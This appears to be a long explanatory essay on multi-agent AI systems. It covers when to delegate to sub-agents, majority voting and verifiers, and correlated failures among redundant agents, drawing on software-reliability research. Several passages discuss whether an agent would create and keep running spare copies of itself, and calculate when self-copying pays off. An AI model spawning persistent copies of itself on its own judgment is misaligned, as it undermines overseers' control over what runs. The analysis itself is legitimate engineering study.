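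Equal budgets make the comparison fair, but they leave out part of the case for sub-agents. The average run used only 4,800 reasoning tokens. Even with tool results added, a run this size is unlikely to fill a 200,000-token window, so the study provides little evidence about whether sub-agents help protect context. It does show that dividing a short task is often wasteful. Anthropic's result is compatible with this finding because it concerns long searches and a team that could use more tokens.

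### How errors grew in each structure

The study reports that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times. This figure is an estimate, based on the tokens in each run, of the extra work that coordination failures caused. It can't be a ratio of failure rates, because a single agent failed 53% of the time on average, and even a team that always failed would fail less than twice as often.

| Structure | Success rate | Turns per task | Error growth within a run | Failure rate relative to one agent |
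|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 46.6% | 7.2 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 11.4 | 17.2 | 1.18 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 26.1 | 7.8 | 0.98 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 27.7 | 4.4 | 1.01 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 44.3 | 5.1 | 1.03 |

The last column is calculated from the success rates, though Kim and colleagues give a slightly higher range, about 1.1 to 1.3. By either set of figures, the teams whose agents communicated failed about as often as a single agent, whatever happened during the run. Error growth did not significantly predict success once the researchers controlled for other measures of coordination.

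The structures did differ in the kinds of mistakes they made. Centralised teams left out something they needed in 8.3% of cases, compared with roughly 16–25% for single agents, probably because the orchestrator saw all the parts and could catch omissions. Hybrid teams had the most coordination failures, such as misread messages or conflicting assignments, at 12.4%, compared with 1.8% for centralised teams. Rounding and unit errors also became slightly more common in hybrid teams.

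The independent teams are the closest to plain redundancy, since about half of their work overlapped. They did worst on five of the six task sets, but this is weak evidence against redundancy, because nothing in those teams compared the overlapping answers, so the repeated work had little chance of correcting a mistake. Across all the teams, the researchers found a small benefit from overlap as the number of agents grew, but it was not statistically significant after they corrected for multiple tests.

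Larger teams also use more of their budget to communicate. In the study, the number of turns grew faster than the number of agents, and the fitted curve predicts 157 turns for ten agents, compared with 7.2 for one. Kim and colleagues conclude that, with a fixed budget, teams of more than three or four agents leave each agent too little for reasoning. Their own test of larger teams is less clear, because Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) finds that teams building web applications use the fewest tokens per agent when they have about eight agents. But total token use rose with every added agent, so eight is not necessarily the best size for limiting cost.

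### Forty-five agents looking for security flaws

One task in Anthropic's August 2026 experiments was unusually easy to divide. The researchers gave 45 agents the same instruction, to find security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and all of them could use a shared forum. They reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which were new and valid. For comparison, the researchers ran independent agents, each searching its own section of code.

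When the agents ran on Claude Mythos Preview, the coordinating group found 266 flaws with 27 million tokens, and the independent agents found 21 with 6.5 million. The group found about 9.9 flaws per million tokens, compared with 3.2 for the independent agents, which looks like a large gain from cooperation.

But the independent agents had been told to search only the core directories, and roughly half of the flaws the group found were outside them. Excluding those flaws, the group found about 5 per million tokens, though that figure still counts the tokens it used outside the core directories. Anthropic describes the two methods as comparable within the core directories. Much of the group's apparent advantage therefore came from its freedom to choose where to look, which a single agent could also have.

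The group found only 12 of the 21 flaws that the independent agents found, despite using four times as many tokens. Someone who wants to find as many flaws as possible therefore has good reason to run both methods. The agents in the group did build their own tools and learn to specialise in particular types of flaw, and Anthropic predicts that this will eventually beat uncoordinated search. A group running on Opus 4.8 found only 41 flaws, so the model also mattered a great deal.

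If one agent in this search misses a flaw, the others can carry on as before, but agents that build something together depend on each other more. Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours making an online fantasy game. With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes to the code, but few were accepted, because many conflicted and the agents abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents avoided conflicts mostly by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both shared files and got most of their changes accepted. Assigning roles or appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference, and all the games were bad.

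### The argument for a single agent

Walden Yan had predicted this kind of trouble in *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (2025). Yan works at Cognition, which makes the programming agent Devin. He imagines an orchestrator that has to build a copy of Flappy Bird, a game in which the player steers a bird between green pipes. It gives the background to one sub-agent and the bird to another. The first misunderstands and makes a background like the one in Super Mario Bros., while the second makes a bird that moves nothing like the original. The orchestrator then has to combine two pieces that don't belong together.

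Telling both sub-agents about the whole game would help with the misunderstanding, but the bird and the background could still clash in style because neither sub-agent sees what the other is doing. Yan argued more generally that every action includes decisions nobody wrote down, and that agents working in parallel make those decisions differently. He recommended one agent that does everything in order, with another model to compress its history if the job gets too long. He admitted that the compression is hard to get right. A single agent on a long job can therefore lose details too, as agents do at a handoff.

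Anthropic described its research system the next day. Simon Willison (2025), a software developer who had been sceptical of running several agents when one good prompt would usually do, wrote that the description had changed his mind. Cosine, which also makes coding agents and so has a commercial interest, replied to Yan in *You Should Build Multi-Agents*, which compares dismissing such systems to dismissing multi-core processors in 2005. The comparison supports Yan's position as much as Cosine's, since extra cores speed up a program only to the extent that its parts can run separately.

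The two sides agreed more than the titles suggest. Yan approved of Claude Code's sub-agents as they were in June 2025, because they usually answered questions for the main agent and wrote no code. Anthropic's research agents also only collected information, and Anthropic agreed that programming was harder to divide. They disagreed mainly about how many valuable tasks resemble research.

Yan partly changed his mind ten months later. In *Multi-Agents* (2026), he reports that Cognition now uses several agents successfully, as long as only one of them writes. The others can review its code or give advice. In one arrangement, a cheaper model asks a more capable one for help when it gets stuck. This worked poorly with Cognition's SWE-1.5, which chose poorly when to ask and what to ask about. It worked better with Claude and GPT models of similar ability, each consulted on what it did best. Cognition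 also has a version of Devin that divides large jobs among other Devins and combines their work. Yan still thinks networks of freely negotiating agents are mostly a distraction.

His revised rule fits the other evidence fairly well. Reading in parallel is safe because two agents can read the same file without affecting each other. Writing in parallel requires either independent parts or agents that can resolve their disagreements, and only Sonnet 5 was at all good at resolving them among the models in Anthropic's game experiment.

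As models improve, some sub-agents may also become unnecessary. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) warns that the software around a model contains assumptions about what the model can't do alone, and that these assumptions go out of date. It reports that sub-agents improved Opus 4.6's results on BrowseComp by 2.8% over the best single-agent runs. BrowseComp is the kind of task that suits sub-agents best, yet this gain is much smaller than the earlier 90.2%. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the earlier one came from a different test and an older model.

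*Agent Decomposition* (Claude briefs, 2026), a third-party summary of an Anthropic workshop, gives an example of removing unneeded sub-agents. An inventory assistant had accumulated a 400-line prompt, too many tools and a layer of sub-agents whose work was hard to see. The presenter replaced most of this with code and "skills", which are modular sets of instructions. He kept one separate agent for work that still benefited from isolation.

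### Delegating only what someone can check

*Intelligent AI Delegation*, by Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind, addresses when an agent should delegate a task at all. It proposes "contract-first decomposition", under which an agent may delegate a task only if someone can verify the result precisely. *DelegateEval* (2026), which builds on this idea, explains that if a result would be too subjective or complex to check reliably, the agent keeps splitting the task into smaller parts until an automated test, a formal proof or another suitable method can show that each part is finished.

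Suppose an agent has to write a report on battery makers. A sub-agent's answer to "describe the state of the industry" would be hard to verify, so the agent could instead delegate "list the ten largest makers by sales, with a source for each figure". A program or a person could then check the list against the sources. Before dividing the report, the agent may consider several ways to do it and get estimates of the success rate, price and duration of each.

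The rule would have helped with the vague instructions in Anthropic's early research system, where sub-agents repeated each other's searches. But applied strictly, it would also prevent much useful delegation. Anthropic notes that research reports rarely have a single correct answer and are hard for a program to evaluate, so it uses a language model to grade them. Whether that counts as precise verification is debatable. Some tasks, such as deciding what the sales figures mean for an investor, may be impossible to divide into parts that anyone can verify, so the delegating agent would have to do them itself.

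Checking every part also doesn't guarantee that the whole will work. In Yan's example, the bird could pass a test that it moves up and down, and the background could pass a test that its pipes scroll, but the two could still look wrong together. The orchestrator therefore needs to check the combined result too. Splitting the task further makes each part easier to check but gives the orchestrator more pieces to combine, so at some point it stops helping.

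The framework's other main requirement is that responsibility remain traceable. If an agent delegates to a second agent, which delegates to a third, a log should show who made each decision. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind suggests AI should occasionally assign humans busywork*, the researchers also warn of a "moral crumple zone", where a person has no real control over the outcome but is in the chain to take the blame. A log doesn't prevent this, since it could record the person's approval of something they had no time to read.

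Existing technical standards don't fully support the framework. The Decoder reports that MCP, a standard for connecting models to tools, can grant or refuse access but can't limit it more finely. A2A, Google's standard for communication between agents, has no cryptographic way to verify results.

The scheme includes fault tolerance. If an agent stops responding or fails a check, the system can diagnose the problem and give the task to another agent. If the failure involves an action that can't be reversed, the system ends the action at once or refers it to a person. The replacement agent doesn't have to exist before the failure, so the scheme gives an agent no reason to keep a copy of itself running. The scheme is a proposal, and the argument for it is based largely on how human organisations work.

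### A reason or a trained habit

Builders have reasons to use sub-agents, but a model that starts one could just be repeating what it learned from training or its instructions. One way to test whether the model is acting for a reason is to see whether its behaviour changes when that reason no longer applies.

The early version of Anthropic's research system did badly by this standard, since it started 50 sub-agents for simple queries. The engineers then added rules to the prompt, which improved the system's behaviour but made it harder to interpret. A lead agent that starts three sub-agents for a comparison may have judged that three were worth using, or it may just be following the rule for comparisons.

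Developers also limit delegation in the software. Anthropic's *Build an orchestration mode*, an example for programmers, has one setting for how many sub-agents can run at once and another for how many the model can queue in one call. Enterprise DNA's *A Reddit user found a hardcoded instruction* reports that Opus 5 has a built-in instruction not to start sub-agents by default. The report is second-hand and rests on one user's discovery. If it is right, Anthropic may have found that the model delegated too readily, or may just have wanted to save tokens.

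In August 2025, Epoch AI predicted that developers would replace such fixed rules by training models, largely through trial and error, to decide how many sub-agents to start and how to divide the work. It expected this training to also correct the tendency to start 50 agents for a simple task.

Yan's account of Cognition's manager agents shows how training of this kind can leave agents with unhelpful habits. Managers trained to delegate small jobs give overly detailed instructions on large ones, even when they don't know the code well enough to get the details right. Agents also assume their sub-agents know what they know, though an agent that reasoned about delegation from first principles would presumably notice that a new sub-agent hadn't read the same files. Sub-agents don't send messages for a manager to pass on to the others, which Yan attributes to training environments where they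 never needed to. Cognition had to correct each of these habits separately.

A model trained to delegate could still act on reasons, just as a doctor who learned in training when to refer patients to a specialist can have a good reason for each referral. The model could learn a fixed response, such as starting four sub-agents whenever a prompt contains the word "research", or it could learn to delegate based on what that would achieve.

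An experiment could test whether an agent weighs the benefits of starting sub-agents or does it out of fixed habit. Researchers could give a model the same question many times, varying only circumstances such as whether the documents contain 500 tokens or 50,000, whether the parts depend on one another, and how much the user says tokens are worth. An agent that weighs the benefits should start fewer sub-agents when the documents are short, the parts are closely linked, or the user says tokens are worth a lot, while an agent with a fixed habit would start about the same number every time. The instructions would have to leave out any rule about how many sub-agents to start, or the experiment would measure obedience to that rule.

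Passing this test would show only that a model had a reason to divide work. The model still might not create backups, much as Cognition's sub-agents never sent messages. If no training task rewarded it for having a spare agent ready when the first one crashed, it has had little opportunity to form a habit of creating one. It would have to work out the benefit for itself, from the task and what it knew about the risk of failure.

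## Voting and checking among repeated attempts

When an agent starts several sub-agents on the same task, they may return different results. The extra attempts are useful only if the agent can get one right answer from those results. It can count votes, which doesn't require knowing what a right answer looks like, or it can test the results and keep one that passes.

### Two out of three

The mathematician John von Neumann made the classic case for voting in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1956). He asked whether a machine could be more reliable than its parts. One of his methods was to run three copies of a machine and use the output that at least two of them gave. In 1962, Lyons and Vanderkulk of IBM applied the idea to computer design under the name *triple modular redundancy*. They divided a computer into modules, tripled each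 module and added a vote after each one. The computer could then tolerate one fault in every module, rather than only one overall.

Suppose each of three agents gives the right answer with probability r, and their failures are independent. All three are right with probability r³. Exactly two are right with probability 3r²(1 − r), because any of the three could be the one that fails. The majority is therefore right with probability

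R = r³ + 3r²(1 − r) = 3r² − 2r³

If r is 0.9, R is 0.972, so voting reduces failures from 10% to 2.8%. If r is 0.5, R is also 0.5, so three agents are no better than one. Below 0.5, voting increases failures. For example, when r is 0.4, R is about 0.35.

The Marquis de Condorcet had described the same pattern in 1785 for juries that decide between two options by majority. His *jury theorem* requires that the jurors err independently. If each is right more than half the time, the majority's chance of being right rises toward 100% as the jury grows. With jurors who are right 60% of the time, a jury of three is right 65% of the time and a jury of 101 about 98%. With jurors who are right 40% of the time, a jury of 101 is right about 2% of the time.

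Independence is a strong assumption for agents that run on the same model, since they may share a misconception and all vote for the same wrong answer.

The threshold of one half, however, is too strict for many of the questions people give to agents. It applies to a choice between two options, but an agent looking up a sales figure can be wrong in many ways. Suppose three agents are each right 40% of the time and never make the same mistake. At least two agree on the right answer 35% of the time. In the other 65% of cases no two agree, so a wrong answer never wins, and the orchestrator can see that it needs more attempts.

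### The voter can fail too

The voter is in series with the agents whose answers it combines. Let v be the probability that the voter fails, and F the probability that the agents outvote the truth. If a failed voter always gives a wrong result, then

system failure = v + (1 − v)F

The table applies this to agents that are each right 90% of the time and a voter that fails 1% of the time.

| Agents | Agents outvote the truth (F) | System fails |
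|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.8% | 3.8% |
| 5 | 0.86% | 1.8% |
| 11 | 0.03% | 1.03% |

More agents reduce F but not v, so the system always fails at least 1% of the time.

Von Neumann assumed that his voters were as unreliable as his other parts. He showed that if a voter is wrong at least one time in six, repeated tripling and voting can't keep a signal reliable. With better parts, he could carry each signal on a bundle of wires and vote throughout the bundle, so that no single intermediate voter was decisive. Lyons and Vanderkulk also considered tripling the voters, so that a faulty one would spoil only one of the three signals going to the next module. But a user wants a single answer, so the final voter has no backup.

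For agents, v depends mostly on how the voter compares answers. A program that counts identical answers almost never miscounts, but it treats "£2,000" and "two thousand pounds" as different votes. A language model can count them as the same answer, but it can also make mistakes that adding more agents will not correct.

### Voting at every step of a long task

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes using voting to get a small language model through the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. The player must move a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, and 20 disks require at least 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575. Cognizant, whose laboratory led the work, writes in its summary, *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), that reasoning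 models tested earlier by Apple researchers failed completely beyond about eight disks.

Meyerson and colleagues gave every move to a new call of the model, which they call a microagent. It saw only the rules, the previous move, the current position and a strategy. The strategy was to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move hadn't moved it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that doesn't involve it. The microagent then wrote down its move and the resulting position for the next one. The context therefore didn't grow as the task went on, and in their trials the error rate per step stayed roughly constant as they added disks.

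Several microagents answered each step, and a program counted identical answers until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. The program needs only k votes for an easy step and collects more when the answers differ.

If each vote is right with probability p, and all the wrong votes go to the same rival answer, the right answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

To see why, take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k votes ahead. Changing every right vote to a wrong one, and every wrong vote to a right one, gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins by k. This new sequence is ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ times as likely as the original. The same ratio holds for every sequence in which the right answer wins, so the odds of the right answer winning are (p/(1 − p))ᵏ to 1.

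For p = 0.99, those odds are 99ᵏ to 1. The chance of a perfect run is the probability for one step raised to the power of 1,048,575.

| Lead required (k) | A step goes wrong | All 1,048,575 steps are right | Expected votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | Practically never | 1.0 million |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | Practically never | 2.1 million |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 34% | 3.2 million |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% | 4.3 million |

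Raising the required lead from three votes to four uses about a third more votes and turns a probable failure into a near-certain success. Each extra vote in the required lead cuts the chance of an error on a given step by a factor of about 99, so a task 99 times as long would need a lead only one vote larger.

This works only if the pieces are small. Suppose each agent makes 100 moves instead of one, and the program compares the whole lists. An agent that is right 99% of the time on each move produces a fully correct list only 37% of the time, and two wrong lists seldom match each other. By the researchers' formula, the cost of the whole task grows in proportion to 1/pᵐ⁻¹, where p is the chance of getting each move right and m is the number of moves per agent. At 99% accuracy, this factor is about 2.7 for 100 moves and about 23,000 for 1,000, though larger pieces save a little because there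 are fewer of them to decide.

### Discarding suspect answers

Before the vote, the system also discarded any answer that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, then asked again. In the full run, answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. In one long answer, the model made an early mistake about which disks it could move, found three legal moves where there should have been one, and went back and forth until it ran out of tokens.

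Suspect answers were so rare that discarding them hardly changed the average error rate, but it reduced the number of steps where the first two votes were both wrong. If errors were independent, at most one or two such steps should have occurred in the whole run. There were many more when the length limit was generous and a program repaired badly formatted answers. Repairing answers worked worse than discarding them because confused answers were then counted as votes.

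One step still needed 18 votes. The smallest disk had just moved, and the right move was to put disk 2 on disk 13. Some microagents read the list of disks on one peg from the wrong end, mistook disk 14 for the top disk and moved disk 13 onto it. They wrote the resulting position in two different ways, so the program's strict matching split the votes for this mistake, just as it would split the votes for "£2,000".

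### The price and limits of the million-step run

Using gpt-4.1-mini and a required lead of three, Meyerson and colleagues completed the puzzle without an error. They had first tested several models on a sample of steps to estimate p and the cost of the full task, aiming for a 95% chance of success. By the formula, a lead of three gives that chance if the model errs on fewer than about one step in 275. The run required at least three calls per step, or more than 3.1 million in all. They estimated that gpt-4.1-mini saved thousands of dollars compared with the other proprietary models. A reasoning model with a higher price per token would have cost more over a million steps even if it never made a mistake. The open model gpt-oss-20B had a lower estimated cost, but its hosting service was less dependable than OpenAI's, which matters for millions of calls.

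A single successful run is weak evidence that the system would succeed 95% of the time, but it is much better evidence about the reliability of individual steps. If the steps are alike and independent, 1,048,575 correct decisions in a row imply, with 95% confidence, that voting fails on fewer than about three steps in a million.

The task suited the method unusually well. People supplied the strategy and divided the work into steps, and each step had one right answer that the researchers knew in advance, so they could easily measure p. They acknowledge that a short ordinary program can also solve the puzzle, but they left out such tools to test whether a model could follow clear instructions for a very long time. Cognizant describes the result as the "flawless execution of a known plan" and leaves making the plan to future work.

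The company also says that no single agent can achieve this result, but that depends on how one counts agents. The microagents all used the same model, had no tools and ended after one answer. The experiment could also be described as one program consulting a single model more than three million times, with a clean context each time. It is clearer evidence for short contexts and frequent votes than for using many agents.

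The researchers also made a first attempt at having agents divide a multiplication problem themselves, with other agents voting on how to divide it and how to combine the results. With enough votes, the system solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and 95% of those with six-digit numbers. Multiplication has exact answers, so these results don't show that agents could divide a legal or scientific question in the same way.

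The steps in ordinary work also vary widely in difficulty, and an average accuracy of 99% can hide a step that most agents get wrong. If agents get one step right only 40% of the time (p = 0.4) and the wrong votes agree, requiring a lead of three votes gives the right answer 23% of the time, and requiring a lead of ten gives it less than 2% of the time. One such step is enough to ruin a million-step task, and requiring a larger lead makes that more likely.

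Attempts must also be harmless to repeat, so a system can't have several agents each pay the same invoice and then vote on the results. The microagents only proposed moves, and the system used the one that won the vote. A system that votes on real-world actions has to collect proposals first and carry out only the winner.

### The Six Sigma Agent

Patel, Surendira and colleagues at Lyzr, a company that sells agent software, make a similar proposal for business tasks in *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026). "Six Sigma" is a manufacturing quality standard that allows at most 3.4 defects per million opportunities. Their system divides a task into small actions and assigns five agents to each action, running on different models such as GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku and Gemini Flash.

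Because business answers vary in wording, the voter can't rely on counting identical ones. A program turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and groups answers whose numbers are close. If the largest group has at least 60% of the votes, a language model picks the best answer from that group. Otherwise, the system adds agents, four at a time, up to 13.

Patel and colleagues' main claim is that agents that are each wrong 5% of the time together reach 3.4 defects per million, 14,700 times fewer than one agent alone. The defect figures are projections, although they appear in a table of experimental results. Patel and colleagues explain in an appendix that the figures follow directly from the formula for a majority vote among independent agents, which for three agents is the same as the formula for triple modular redundancy. The paper doesn't give the number of actions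 tested. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than 3.4 per million would take about 880,000 actions in a row without an error, or more than 100,000 workflows of the size they describe.

For 13 agents that are each wrong 5% of the time, the formula gives about 1.0 defects per million, not 3.4. The figure of 3.4 is the standard itself, and 13 is the smallest odd number of agents that meets it.

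A system that starts with five agents also doesn't achieve the error rate of 13, because its stated rule is to accept an answer as soon as three of the five agree. At least three of the five are wrong about 1,160 times in a million, and if they agree on the same wrong answer, the other eight agents never vote. Elsewhere the researchers describe a 3–2 split as contested. Even if the system always added agents after such a split, four or more of the first five would still be wrong about 30 times in a million.

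Some of their other figures do appear to be measurements. They report that about 11% of actions had contested votes, from 8% for financial documents to 14% for contracts, and that running five agents in parallel took 47% longer than running one. The correlation between agents' errors, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always err together, was about 0.08 across different models. Even that small correlation allows up to about 4,000 defects per million under the researchers' formula for correlated errors.

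The contested votes also don't fit a uniform 5% error rate, which would make two or more of five agents wrong only 2.3% of the time. Some actions are probably much harder than others, although the voter may also have counted correct answers with different wording as different answers. In one example, 13 agents split 9–4 over an exception in a 47-page software licence. If each agent has a 4 in 13 chance of being wrong on a question, 13 of them reach the wrong majority about 7% of the time. These calculations also leave out v, since none of them includes mistakes by the language model that picks the final answer.

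The proposal is more convincing in its use of split votes, which can alert an orchestrator to disagreement that a single answer would not reveal. In another example, five agents split 3–2 on whether a security problem was "Critical" or "High". Four more agents brought the vote to 6–3 for "Critical", and the disagreement also led to a human review.

### Checking instead of voting

*The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a position paper that draws on cybernetics, groups majority voting with other forms of redundancy: choosing the best of several answers, debate between agents and using a language model as a judge. It leaves open how to combine conflicting verdicts and how to limit the communication that checking requires.

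Voting works if the right answer is the most common one, while testing requires at least one right attempt and a test that identifies it. Suppose an agent solves a programming problem 30% of the time, and five agents try it independently. A perfect test would find a working program 83% of the time, because that is how often at least one agent succeeds. A majority of the five succeeds only 16% of the time. If each agent solves the problem 95% of the time, the two rates differ by less than one percentage point.

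A good test, where one exists, is therefore better than a vote. For example, at the step that needed 18 votes in the million-step run, the wrong answers put disk 13 on top of disk 2. The rules forbid this, and a few lines of code could have rejected those answers at once. But fully checking each move against the strategy would mean working out the right move, which would make the microagents unnecessary.

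Voting makes most sense when checking an answer is about as hard as producing it. To check which liability exception applies in a long contract, an agent has to read the contract again, so it might as well add its own vote. Even voting is difficult for an open-ended report, because two good reports can differ in almost every sentence.

### Verifiers that stop too soon

When a check requires too much judgement for a simple program, an orchestrator can start a sub-agent whose only job is to test the work. Anthropic says these verifying sub-agents work well across many fields. The verifier receives the finished work, the criteria for success and the tools for testing. It doesn't need to know how or why another agent built the work that way, so little information can get lost in the handoff. In Anthropic's example, when a check fails, the programming agent receives the list of problems and tries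 again. If three attempts fail, the program reports an error instead of returning unverified work. Later attempts are not independent of the first, but they can be better than retries without feedback.

According to Anthropic, the most serious weakness of verifiers is that they approve work too early. A verifier may run only one or two tests and approve the work when they pass. Suppose an agent's work is right 30% of the time, and any faulty version fails exactly one of ten tests. A verifier that runs two tests at random misses the fault 80% of the time. If the orchestrator retries until a result passes, the accepted result is right only about 35% of the time, barely above the 30% it would get without a verifier. More retries don't raise that figure, but more tests do. With five tests it is 46%, and with all ten every accepted result is right, at least as far as the tests can show.

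Anthropic recommends telling the verifier exactly what to do, such as to run all the tests and report every failure, instead of asking it to make sure the work is fine. The verifier should also try unusual cases and inputs that ought to fail. For example, a login page that accepts any password would pass a test that only tries the right one.

A verifier can still ignore an instruction to run every test. For programming tasks, Wang and colleagues suggest that the surrounding software, rather than the agent, run the tests after every change and put the results into the agent's context. If a test failed, the software would reject any further change that didn't come with a diagnosis of the failure. This prevents skipped tests, but someone still has to write good ones.

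A separate verifier may also become less necessary as orchestrators improve. Anthropic says more capable orchestrators, from about Opus 4.5 on, can increasingly judge their sub-agents' work directly. It says separate verifiers remain useful when the orchestrator is weaker, when a check needs special tools, or when the designer wants a fixed checkpoint. An orchestrator that has misunderstood the user's request will judge the work by the wrong standard, or give that standard to the verifier, unless the criteria come directly from the user.

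## When redundant agents fail together

If three attempts each fail 5% of the time, all three fail about once in 8,000 tasks, provided their failures are independent. In a *common-cause failure*, one cause makes several redundant components fail together. For agents, the cause could be a misleading question, a misconception their models share, or false information on a web page they all read. Software engineers met the same problem in the 1980s, when some hoped to make programs reliable by having several people separately write versions of the same program.

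### Twenty-seven programs for one job

In their method, *N-version programming*, N programmers work from the same specification without talking to one another. A computer runs all N programs on every input and uses the majority's output. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether programs written this way fail independently.

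Students at the University of Virginia wrote nine programs and students at the University of California, Irvine, wrote eighteen. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. To enter the experiment, a program had to pass 200 random tests. Each program got a different set so that the tests wouldn't remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared 241 results per input with those of a reference program.

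The programs were reliable. Six never failed, and the average program failed on about 700 of the million inputs. If they had failed independently at these rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 inputs. In fact, two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those.

Some of the programmers made the same mistakes. Four of them compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which makes no difference in exact arithmetic but does when a computer rounds. More than one checked whether three points lie on a straight line by testing for an angle of 0 degrees and forgot 180. Programs from both universities shared failures, and the program by the most experienced real-time programmer had several faults in common with the others.

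Voting still cut the failure rate by about 94%, from 7 in 10,000 inputs for single programs to about 4 in 100,000 for groups of three. But given the individual failure rates, the groups would have failed on about one input in a million if the programs had failed independently.

### Inputs that are hard for everyone

Programs can fail together even if their authors have nothing in common except the problem. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explain why. They imagine the whole population of programs that people might write for a specification, and let θ(x) be the proportion that fail on input x. Two programs picked at random then both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Over all inputs, weighted by how often each occurs, the chance that both fail is

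E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term on the right is the value we would get if failures were independent. The second is the variance of θ, which is zero only if every input is equally hard. So picking the programs independently doesn't make their failures independent.

Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins tossed together under one of two equally likely conditions. Each coin lands tails 40% of the time under the first condition and 60% under the second. Overall, each lands tails half the time, but both land tails 26% of the time, not the 25% expected if they were independent.

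The effect can be much larger. Suppose agents fail half the time on the hardest fifth of their inputs and never on the rest, so they fail 10% of the time overall. If their failures were independent, a majority vote among three would fail 2.8% of the time. But it actually fails 10% of the time, the same as one agent, because voting doesn't help on the hard inputs, where each agent is right only half the time.

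In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, the average program fails twice in 10,000 runs, and no input causes more than a tenth of the population to fail. Getting the failure rate below one in a billion takes 17 programs, whereas the formula that assumes independent failures gives five. If more than half the population fails on some inputs, adding programs makes the majority vote more likely to be wrong on those inputs. In another example, the overall failure rate is lowest with seven programs.

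### What the critics said

Algirdas Avižienis, who had helped propose N-version programming, and several of his former students rejected the relevance of Knight and Leveson's experiment. They objected that it used a small problem, too little testing and a casual way of working, and they thought a stricter process would have removed most of the faults. Their own experiment at UCLA, with six programs in six languages, had found few identical faults.

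Nearly five years after first publishing their result, Knight and Leveson responded to the UCLA team in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They argued that UCLA had counted identical faults, but a vote depends on whether programs fail on the same input, which quite different faults can cause. Knight and Leveson's programs also failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. UCLA's 64-page specification had even prescribed the algorithms, which left the programmers little room to differ. According to Knight and Leveson, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, a NASA-led follow-up with 20 programs from four universities, used a method close to UCLA's and also rejected the assumption that programs fail independently.

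Knight and Leveson had the better argument about independence, since they could find no evidence that their critics had tested it. But their claim concerned only one problem, and they never said voting was useless.

The critics had a better point about what counts as a failure. Knight and Leveson counted every input on which a majority of programs failed, even if their wrong answers differed. One critic replied that the system gives a wrong result only when the wrong answers match. Knight and Leveson thought that definition let a program become "reliable" by never answering. Which view is right depends on whether the system can safely stop. When the two programs controlling the flaps of the Airbus A310 disagreed, the system disconnected and backup procedures took over. On a Swedish railway that also ran two programs, a disagreement turned the signals red. An orchestrator can often stop and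 ask someone too, but it gets no warning if its agents agree on a wrong answer.

Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that when the required failure rate is extremely low, no experiment can justify assuming that redundant programs fail independently. Showing with 95% confidence that two programs fail together less than once in a billion runs would take about three billion runs without a joint failure.

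### The beta-factor model

When engineers can't measure how hard each input is, they often use a simpler model called the *beta-factor model*. It splits each component's failures into a fraction β, which have a cause that affects all the components, and a remainder, which are independent. *More Agents, More Reliable* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) takes this model from an international standard for safety systems and applies it to agents.

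Suppose three agents each fail with probability q. The shared cause strikes with probability c = βq. If it doesn't strike, each agent fails independently with probability

r = (q − c) / (1 − c)

and the vote fails if at least two agents do. The whole therefore fails with probability

c + (1 − c)(3r² − 2r³)

If q is 0.1 and β is 0.3, then c is 0.03 and r is about 0.072. The vote fails 4.4% of the time, compared with 2.8% if the agents failed independently.

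| Share of failures with a common cause (β), for agents that each fail 10% of the time | Vote of three fails | Vote of five fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.8% | 0.9% |
| 10% | 3.3% | 1.6% |
| 30% | 4.4% | 3.3% |
| 50% | 5.8% | 5.1% |
| 100% | 10% | 10% |

No number of agents can bring the failure rate below c, so extra agents soon stop being worth their tokens.

In the same model, shared causes of failure weaken the argument for self-copying. In the task worth 100, the agent failed 20% of the time, and an independent copy added 16 and cost 5. If 15 of those 20 percentage points have a cause that would also stop the copy, both fail 15.3% of the time. The copy then adds only about 4.7, less than it costs. It breaks even when about 73% of the agent's failures have a shared cause.

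How many agents fail together depends on the cause. A copy in another data centre is safe from the original's power cut, but it has the same misconceptions because it has the same weights. The model is crude because it assumes that a cause affects either one agent or all of them, whereas Eckhardt and Lee's account allows for an input that makes a third of them fail.

### Language models that choose the same wrong answer

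Two studies from 2025 measured how far language models share their mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) calculated how often two models picked the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models, they agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the wrong options. On another, with 349 models, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

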